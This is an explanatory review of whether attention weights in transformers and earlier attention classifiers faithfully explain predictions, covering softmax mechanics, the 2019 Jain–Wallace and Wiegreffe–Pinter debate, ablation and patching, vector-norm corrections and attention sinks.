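# Whether attention weights explain what a transformer model does

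## What is an attention weight, and what would it have to do to explain a prediction?

A transformer is a neural network that processes each word in a text using information from other words in it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models today are transformers. The operation that passes information between words is called attention. For each word, it produces attention weights, which add up to 1 and specify how much the word takes from each position available to it. When displayed as shades of colour over a sentence, these weights seem to explain why the model gave its output, and people have often presented them as an explanation. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed in print about whether the weights do explain the output.

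### One head, one step

A model works on tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total at a given position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

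Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much of the second position's value is passed to the first.

To update a position, the head takes the query there and forms its dot product with the key at each available position, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high total means a good match. The head then divides every total by the square root of the length of the key vector. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has a variance equal to the vector's length. They suspected that such large scores would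 leave the next operation with gradients too small to learn from. That next operation, the softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, $q_i$ is the query at $i$, $k_j$ is the key at $j$, $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and $m$ runs over all positions that $i$ can attend to.

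Suppose a head is updating the position of "mice" in the text "cats chase mice", and the scaled scores are 2 for "chase", 1 for "cats" and 0 for "mice". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Only the differences between the scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. A word's weight can also change when nothing about that word has changed. If the score of "mice" rose from 0 to 2, the weight on "chase" would fall from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the score of "chase" stayed at 2. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, and the head has to distribute the whole total even when no word is useful. In trained models, much of it often goes to an "attention sink", usually the first token.

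The head next multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. With toy values of (0, 1) for "cats", (1, 0) for "chase" and (1, 1) for "mice", the sum is (0.76, 0.33). An output matrix stretches this short vector back to the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream at the position of "mice". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, put the whole step in a form close to this:

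$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j} a^{h}_{ij}\; x_j W^{h}_V W^{h}_O$$

The vector $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $h$ counts the layer's heads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are a head's value and output matrices. The attention weight is a single number in each term of the sum. The rest of the term, $x_j$ and the two matrices applied to it, determines what information reaches position $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is completely separable from what information it moves, so a word can have a large weight and still contribute little.

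### The rest of the model

Researchers have done much of this work on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) reports that it has about 124 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position. For a text of ten tokens, each head computes 55 weights, because the first position can draw only on itself, the second on two positions, and so on up to ten. The 144 heads together compute 7,920 weights for one short sentence, so a single attention map shows either a selection of these weights or an average of them.

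Every layer also contains a feed-forward block, a small network that transforms the residual stream at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. In GPT-2 small, that sum has 157 terms (leaving aside normalisation and constant offsets), and one head's attention weights directly concern only one of them.

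The feed-forward terms also affect the prediction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the expected next word is "Mary". The model still did the task well when they knocked out any one feed-forward block except the first, but it could no longer do it when they knocked out all the blocks after the first together. Attention weights contain no record of what these blocks compute.

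GPT-2 is a causal model, which means that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) dropped this restriction. Its smaller model also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but each position can use information from the text on both sides. The model learns by filling in words rather than by continuing a text. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them and has the model predict the originals.

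The difference affects which weights an attention map can show. In "the nurse said she", a causal model can have a weight from "she" to "nurse" but none from "nurse" to "she", whereas BERT has both. This matters when researchers compare sentences that differ only in a pronoun. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last position, while a BERT-style classifier usually predicts the label from a special marker placed in front of the text, so the weights people draw for it are often those from that marker.

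### Why the weights look like an explanation

Attention weights are already part of the transformer, whereas most ways of explaining a neural network add something from outside, such as a simpler model fitted to imitate it. The weights lie on the path from input to output, and training has shaped them for the task. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) give this link between the input and the rest of the network as the reason so many researchers used the weights as explanations. Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested, in the paper that introduced the transformer, that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they reported that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentences.

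The weights are also easy to draw. They are positive and sum to one, so they can be read as percentages, and they connect words to words, so a reader can judge them without mathematics. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) draws a line from each word to each word it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. In its example, head 4-11 of GPT-2 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) puts most of its weight on the previous word. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) uses the same kind of drawing to show other heads that pick out list items, verbs, or the words an acronym stands for.

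Such pictures can suggest what to investigate. Seven years later, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) traced which heads of GPT-2 feed into which others and again found head 4-11. Of all the heads, this one had the strongest link into the keys of each of the model's five "induction heads", which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. So the 2019 drawing correctly showed where the head attends, but it took a different kind of analysis to find what that attention is for and which later parts of the model use it.

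According to Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early work assumed that a word with a high attention weight must matter for the decision, but rarely said so outright. This assumption is an empirical claim and could be false.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model can be global, describing how the model behaves in general, or local, explaining one decision. Bibal and colleagues treat attention mainly as a local explanation, although some researchers use it to describe what a head does across many texts. The standard distinction for local explanations, between plausibility and faithfulness, comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. A map over the words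 of a text is therefore faithful if it correctly shows which words the output depended on.

An explanation can be plausible and useful while being entirely unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task, because they learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights don't show what the model used. In a more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge believes in a line of reasoning that never took place, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as possibly the worst case. The risk extends beyond invented systems. Lincroft and colleagues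 cite earlier research in which users systematically gave causal meaning to highlighted regions that the model did not rely on.

Asking people whether a map looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparing the map with the words that human annotators marked as important, since a model may reach its answer, right or wrong, through other words. In their view, being part of the model does not count in attention's favor, and the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as any other claim.

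A map over words ranks them by how much they mattered to the decision. An experimenter can test the ranking by erasing the highest-ranked words and checking whether the prediction changes, or by erasing the lowest-ranked words and checking whether it stays the same. This test assumes that each word contributes independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The assumption fails for "not bad", because neither word has a contribution of its own.

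They also advise against expecting a yes-or-no answer about whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find one. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given range of inputs. I see no reason to treat attention weights differently.

### What "the model attended to X" can mean

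Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and in one head the last position has an attention weight of 0.67 on "Colosseum". Someone who reports that the model attended to "Colosseum" could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that this head, at this position, read mostly from the position of "Colosseum". The weight itself proves this. But the claim covers only one head, and it is about a position rather than a word. By the middle layers, the residual stream at "Colosseum" also holds whatever earlier heads have added there, and Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream's space at a given position is often used for information about other tokens.

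A stronger claim is that the output depends on the word, meaning that a different word in that place would have changed the output. No number recorded in the actual run can settle this alone, because the claim is about a run that did not happen. A head may read from a word and write something that later layers cancel or never use. The answer may also depend on the word through other heads. If replacing "Colosseum" changes the answer, then the output depended on the word, but this doesn't show whether the head being examined contributed.

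The most ambitious claim is that the model used "Colosseum" because the word names a building whose city it has learned. Showing that the prediction depends on the word does not establish this, because the word carries several kinds of information at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for this prompt (the internal values the model computes before answering) also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. To support such a reason, an experimenter has to vary one of these properties while holding the others fixed.

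### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing an input word or part of the model, such as the output of one head, and measuring how the model's output changes. The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual average. They instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of comparable sentences, which removes the information that varies between sentences but keeps what is constant. Either method tests whether the model needed the component, but not what the model used it for.

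Activation patching replaces the component's value with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry the difference between the two landmarks. If the other prompt were an Italian translation, the procedure would instead locate where the model stores the language of the text. An experimenter can also patch only a head's attention weights and leave its value vectors unchanged, which tests the weights rather than the head as a whole.

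What patching shows depends on the direction of the copying. If copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run destroys the answer "Rome", the patched component was necessary for that answer. If copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run produces "Rome", the component was sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. One reason is redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the heads normally responsible for a task are ablated, so a small drop after an ablation does not prove that the ablated head contributed nothing in the ordinary run.

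A patching result also covers only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that process which leader is named, but misses any that establish that the answer should be a country, because those behave the same way in both runs.

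## Does the prediction change when the attention is changed?

The dispute over attention as an explanation began in 2019 with interventions of this kind, on models much simpler than GPT-2. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and an output layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each word therefore has exactly one weight, with no heads or layers to choose between. The tasks included judging whether a film review is positive, telling from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes, and answering questions about news articles.

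Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, moving them to different words should change the prediction. Words with high weights should also rank highly on other measures of importance.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 1 means positive, and the attention map suggests "waste" as the reason. They left the hidden states and output layer unchanged but replaced the attention weights with a set that favoured "was". The score was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

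They shuffled the weights 100 times for every test text. In many texts the median change was small even though one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost alone. For a single alternative set $\tilde{\alpha}$, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \tilde{\alpha}),\, \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon$$

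Here $x$ is the text, $\hat{\alpha}$ is the original set of weights and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. TVD (total variation distance) measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and $\epsilon$ is the largest movement allowed, 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The search often got close to that maximum.

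The model's own equation shows why this is possible. With $h_t$ for the hidden state at word $t$, $\theta$ for the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a total into a probability, a classifier with two classes computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The number $s_t$ is how strongly one hidden state, taken alone, points to the positive class. The prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. If three words have values of 3, 3 and 0, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give 2.7. The film reviews average 179 tokens, so a great many sets of weights can give the same average.

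When only a few words indicate the answer, the attention weights can change much less before the prediction changes. For discharge summaries that the model classified as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace treat this case as an exception and suggest that a few words identify these patients, so the model has to use them.

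### Comparison with gradients and deletion

For their other test, they compared the attention ranking with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output would change if the word's input changed very slightly (they held the attention weights fixed while computing it). Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of words and ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of the pairs in the same order.

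On the classification tasks, the average tau between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler model in which each hidden state comes from one word alone, and its average tau was between 0.65 and 0.81. They think the BiLSTM's values are lower because any word can influence any hidden state, while the attention map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

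In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that avoids this problem and is easier for attention weights to pass. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Serrano and Smith measured a state's importance by setting its weight to zero, rescaling the other weights to sum to one, and rerunning the output layer.

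Erasing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in models that used attention to combine sentences, erasing the highest weight left the decision unchanged for more than four-fifths of the documents in every dataset, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to combine. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

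Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's decision changed. If the ranking is good, a few erasures should be enough. For comparison, they also ordered the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the final attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Attention often did better than a random order, and Serrano and Smith call it a noisy predictor of importance. They don't claim that the gradient order is the best possible, because finding the smallest set of weights that changes a decision would take far too long. The experiment therefore shows that a better ranking than attention exists, but not how far attention is from the best one.

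The amount of mixing made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when a word's hidden state drew only on its close neighbours, and sooner still when it drew on no other word. In the models with no mixing, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. Both papers thus found attention most informative when each weight applies to the content of a single word. This suggests that attention is less informative in transformers, which mix information between positions in every layer.

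### Training a model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing, but not the experiments with altered weights. In those experiments, Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them. The experiments did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

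Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained the same BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. For telling world news from business news, learned attention scored 0.964 and uniform attention 0.960. When the weights make no difference to a task, it means little that shuffling them leaves the predictions unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

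They next trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without adversarial training. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the copies attended to much the same words. On summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights differed so much between copies that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

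The main experiment trained a whole new model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ mark the new and the original model, KL is another measure of how much two sets of attention weights differ, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes the new model's attention further from the original's. The new model had to use the same parameters for every text, so its attention weights could not be set separately to suit each one.

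On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a model whose attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD above 0.4 and whose F1 score was about the same. Increasing the JSD further lowered F1 much more on some tasks than on others. For full-length film reviews, F1 fell only from about 0.906 to 0.888 at an average JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum. For diabetes, at a JSD of 0.693, F1 fell to 0.643, well below the 0.706 that uniform weights achieve. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but less easy than it had appeared from the text-by-text search.

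They also tested whether the weights would help a different model. They replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processes each word without seeing the others, and gave it attention weights from various sources. The table lists the F1 scores.

| Model and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
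| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single-word network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single-word network, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single-word network, from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Single-word network, from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and the adversarial weights were far worse on every task except anemia. The BiLSTM's original weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task. But Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the importance measured here as independent of the model. A faithful explanation has to identify the words that the BiLSTM's own predictions depended on, and this result doesn't establish that they depended on these words.

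### Must an explanation be unique?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention gives *an* explanation, though not necessarily the only one. Suppose a review calls a film both "a waste of time" and "a bore", and either phrase is enough to classify the review as negative. If a model relied on "waste", an attention map that highlights "waste" correctly explains the prediction, even though relying on "bore" would have led to the same one.

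But people usually take the map to mean that the review came out negative because of the word "waste". Moving the weight elsewhere in the same model tests that causal claim directly, and if the score stays at 0.01, the claim fails for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that requiring uniqueness makes sense under this stricter definition of explanation. The experiment still does not show that the *word* "waste" was irrelevant, because the BiLSTM may already have copied information about it into the hidden states of neighbouring words. Testing whether the word mattered would require deleting or replacing it.

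A separately trained adversary provides weaker evidence on this point because it is a different model. Two models can reach the same answers by relying on different input words, in which case each attention map could be faithful to its own model. The adversary does show that good predictions alone are not enough to infer that a model must have attended to particular words.

### Is agreement with gradients a fair standard?

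Jain and Wallace did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as true measures of a word's importance. They also admitted that Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in which neither word matters, and that this noise could lower the score. But they argued that the noise should affect all comparisons equally, and gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention on every dataset except one.

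This defence does not carry over to transformers. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods, which score each input word's contribution to an output. Because one of their models, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), has many attention heads, they used a procedure called attention rollout to combine the weights from all layers into one score per word. The rollout scores' average tau with the five methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across five datasets.

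Attention fails the 2019 standard, but most of the attribution methods would fail it too. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, while DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. The tau between their rankings was between 0.003 and 0.15. Only closely related methods agreed well. For example, Integrated Gradients and a variant built on it had a tau of 0.39 to 0.55. On all five datasets, DeepLIFT's ranking was closer to attention rollout's than to LIME's or Integrated Gradients'.

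Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention. Low agreement between two methods means that either at least one ranking is wrong or the methods measure different things, but we can't tell which from the correlation alone. Their own proposal, to try several methods and have people check which explanations match human intuition, is less convincing because it tests only plausibility.

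### From one attention layer to many

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the debate had mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. They cite two findings that limit how far the results generalise. Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of these networks are very similar to one another, so averaging them with different weights can hardly change the result. Vashishth and colleagues found that random weights barely affect text classification, but uniform weights badly damage a translation system.

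Interventions are also harder to interpret in a transformer. An experimenter can overwrite the attention weights in a classifier with one attention layer while every hidden state stays fixed. But changing the attention weights in one layer of a transformer alters the residual stream, which changes the queries, keys and values in every later layer. An experimenter who changes attention throughout the model therefore also changes the representations that later layers attend to.

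Raw attention weights are never negative, so a map of them cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. For example, a model that classifies the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" as positive may give "dull" a large weight, and that word may lower its confidence in the label. Highlighting "dull" would then make it look like a reason for the positive label when it is a reason against it.

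Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a measurement. They take the input component $x^*$ that an explanation scores highest in absolute value, remove it, and compute how far the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$ falls:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

A positive score should go with a positive $\Delta C$. If removing the component makes the model *more* confident, the explanation has the direction wrong, and Liu and colleagues count a violation. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks. Most had trouble with the test, and the methods that can only give positive scores, including raw attention, did worst. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, greatly reduced the violations. The only transformers in the study were two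 models that answer questions about images. The text tasks used LSTMs and convolutional networks, so we can learn little from the study about attention in language models.

The highlighted input may still be important despite such a violation. Liu and colleagues show cases in which the size of the weights tracks importance well but the direction is wrong. A map can therefore show fairly well which inputs mattered while misleading readers about which ones supported the answer.

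### Raising attention inside language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed how much attention next-word prediction models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They thought these tokens might carry earlier context forward. If so, and if attention is what makes these tokens useful, more attention to them should help the model use distant context.

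The method adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. A bonus of 2 multiplies the token's exponential by about 7.4, but its weight rises by a smaller factor because all the weights must still sum to 1. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on these positions rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Both increases are small in absolute terms.

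Neither GPT-2 nor LLaMA-3.2-1B improved significantly at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse with every bonus size, by up to 5 percentage points on the study's measure of how much is lost with distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes processing that happens elsewhere, and that these tokens matter through what the model has computed at their positions.

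Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the probability of the correct word fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random words. A new comma gives the model an extra position for computation, while the bonus only redirects attention towards existing positions. The comparison isn't clean, because the random words were inserted at random places rather than at clause boundaries.

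The evidence against attention is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and each LLaMA result rests on two random seeds. The biggest loss in LLaMA-3.2-3B came with a bonus of only 0.1, the weakest they tried, so it may well be due to chance. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, where the shift may have been smaller. Because they applied the bonus in every layer, it also changed the content of the positions it pointed to, so the experiment does not separate reading from content as cleanly as the conclusion requires.

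Dangal and Shakya also tested how well models retrieve a name from earlier in a text. They say that the comparison between OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3.2-1B contradicts what one would predict from attention, but this seems to be mistaken. At 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 82% in OPT and by 90% in LLaMA, and OPT, which kept more of its attention, also retrieved more names (84% against 58.5%). Two models are too few to establish a link between attention and retrieval, but these results aren't evidence against one.

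Even a flawless version of the intervention would test only whether extra attention to function words makes a model better, but an explanation needs only to show what the ordinary attention weights contributed to the ordinary output.

### The case for using something else

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should keep trying to use attention for this purpose. They observe that in most of the debate, the goal is to tell a developer faithfully which input words mattered most for a prediction, and other methods exist to do that. Gradient-times-input, for example, multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's input vector. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the word, and the product estimates what the word contributed. Another method, occlusion, ablates single input words.

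Their main reason is that these methods usually cover the whole computation, from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. They also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them instead of attention. Convenience doesn't justify choosing attention, because computing a gradient takes about one line of code. They also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. A developer who looked only at the attention map would have missed that the models depended on those words.

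The most serious problem with this proposal is that attribution methods disagree with each other, as Neely and colleagues later measured. A developer who replaces attention with attribution still has to choose a method, and LIME and DeepLIFT may rank the words of the same text almost independently. Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any one method, and they list known faults. For example, blanking out a word creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may drop because the text is strange and not because the word was important. They add that a list of scores for single words explains a complicated model only in a very narrow sense.

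They also see uses for attention that are unrelated to ranking words. They think that finding out what individual heads do is a good research goal, and that attention can help other users, such as people who complete a task faster with its highlights. Kadem and Zheng similarly argue that attention maps can suggest hypotheses about a mechanism, which researchers then have to confirm by ablation or a comparable intervention.

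In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) say that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are incorrect. They propose extracting the part of each attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention. They report that, on tasks that require context, efficient attention provides minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the model's output. If they are right, attention can explain predictions, but only once this part is separated from the rest, which the usual picture of raw weights over a sentence does not do.

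## Why can a word with a large attention weight contribute little?

An attention head multiplies each word's attention weight by a vector for that word and adds the result to the residual stream, but an attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and the word "waste" a weight of 0.1. If the comma's vector has length 0.1 and the vector for "waste" has length 5, the comma adds a vector of length 0.08 and "waste" adds one of length 0.5. "Waste" then contributes about six times as much as the comma, even though the map shows it with one eighth of the comma's weight.

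### Long and short vectors in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the vector it multiplies, $f(x_j)$. Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output matrix, which is what the head would pass on at a weight of 1. They take the contribution of position $j$ to be the length of $a_{ij} f(x_j)$.

They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT. Each passage had BERT's standard markers, an opening marker before the text and a separator after each of its two paragraphs. These markers, along with commas and periods, had very large attention weights but generally contributed little. Their vectors tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for commas and periods. For all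 other tokens it was −0.06, close to no correlation.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT gives separators large weights, yet changing those weights does not affect its predictions of hidden words. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when the text contains nothing relevant to it. The separators' short vectors help explain this result, since a head can give a short vector a large weight and still get almost nothing from it.

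BERT also reduces the contribution of common words like "the" by shortening their vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common first, and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, but only 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Someone who looks only at the weights would miss this effect.

For ordinary words, the correction is usually smaller. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22% of their mean. With that spread, a word with ten times the weight of another will almost always contribute more, but the order of two words with weights of 0.30 and 0.25 can easily reverse. The lengths vary much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in one head of layer 2.

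Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the German word that had the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with vector lengths included. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that agreement with a reference does not prove faithfulness. The better reason to include the vectors is that the head multiplies each weight by its vector.

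However, the measure accounts only for a vector's length, not its direction. Two vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions sum to zero, and a long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use. A position can therefore add a long vector to the head's output without changing the model's answer.

### Attention sinks

In language models that read from left to right, the position with a large weight and a short vector is usually the first one, which often holds a marker for the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured attention in three Llama 3.1 models over 170 prompts. The first position received an average weight above 0.8 in 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. The paper's introduction gives "almost 80%" as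 a share of attention, but that figure is a share of heads. Since 78% of the largest model's heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, it receives at least 62% of all attention in that model.

The softmax is part of the reason, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. When it is, the head attends sharply to the apostrophe, which has the longest value vector. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, which has the shortest, so it adds little to the residual stream. If it spread its attention evenly instead, it would add an average of unrelated vectors.

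A sink with a value vector near zero works like a volume control. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show this by separating the sink from the other positions:

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j \;\approx\; (1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i,\text{sink}}}$$

If the sink has a weight of 0.9 and two words have 0.06 and 0.04, the head mixes the words in the same proportions as it would with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no sink, but the result is a tenth as strong. When the sink's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the other weights halve on average, even if the words' relative importance is unchanged. This makes it harder to compare weights between sentences. Fu and colleagues also set the first token's value vector to zero, and the models' performance hardly changed.

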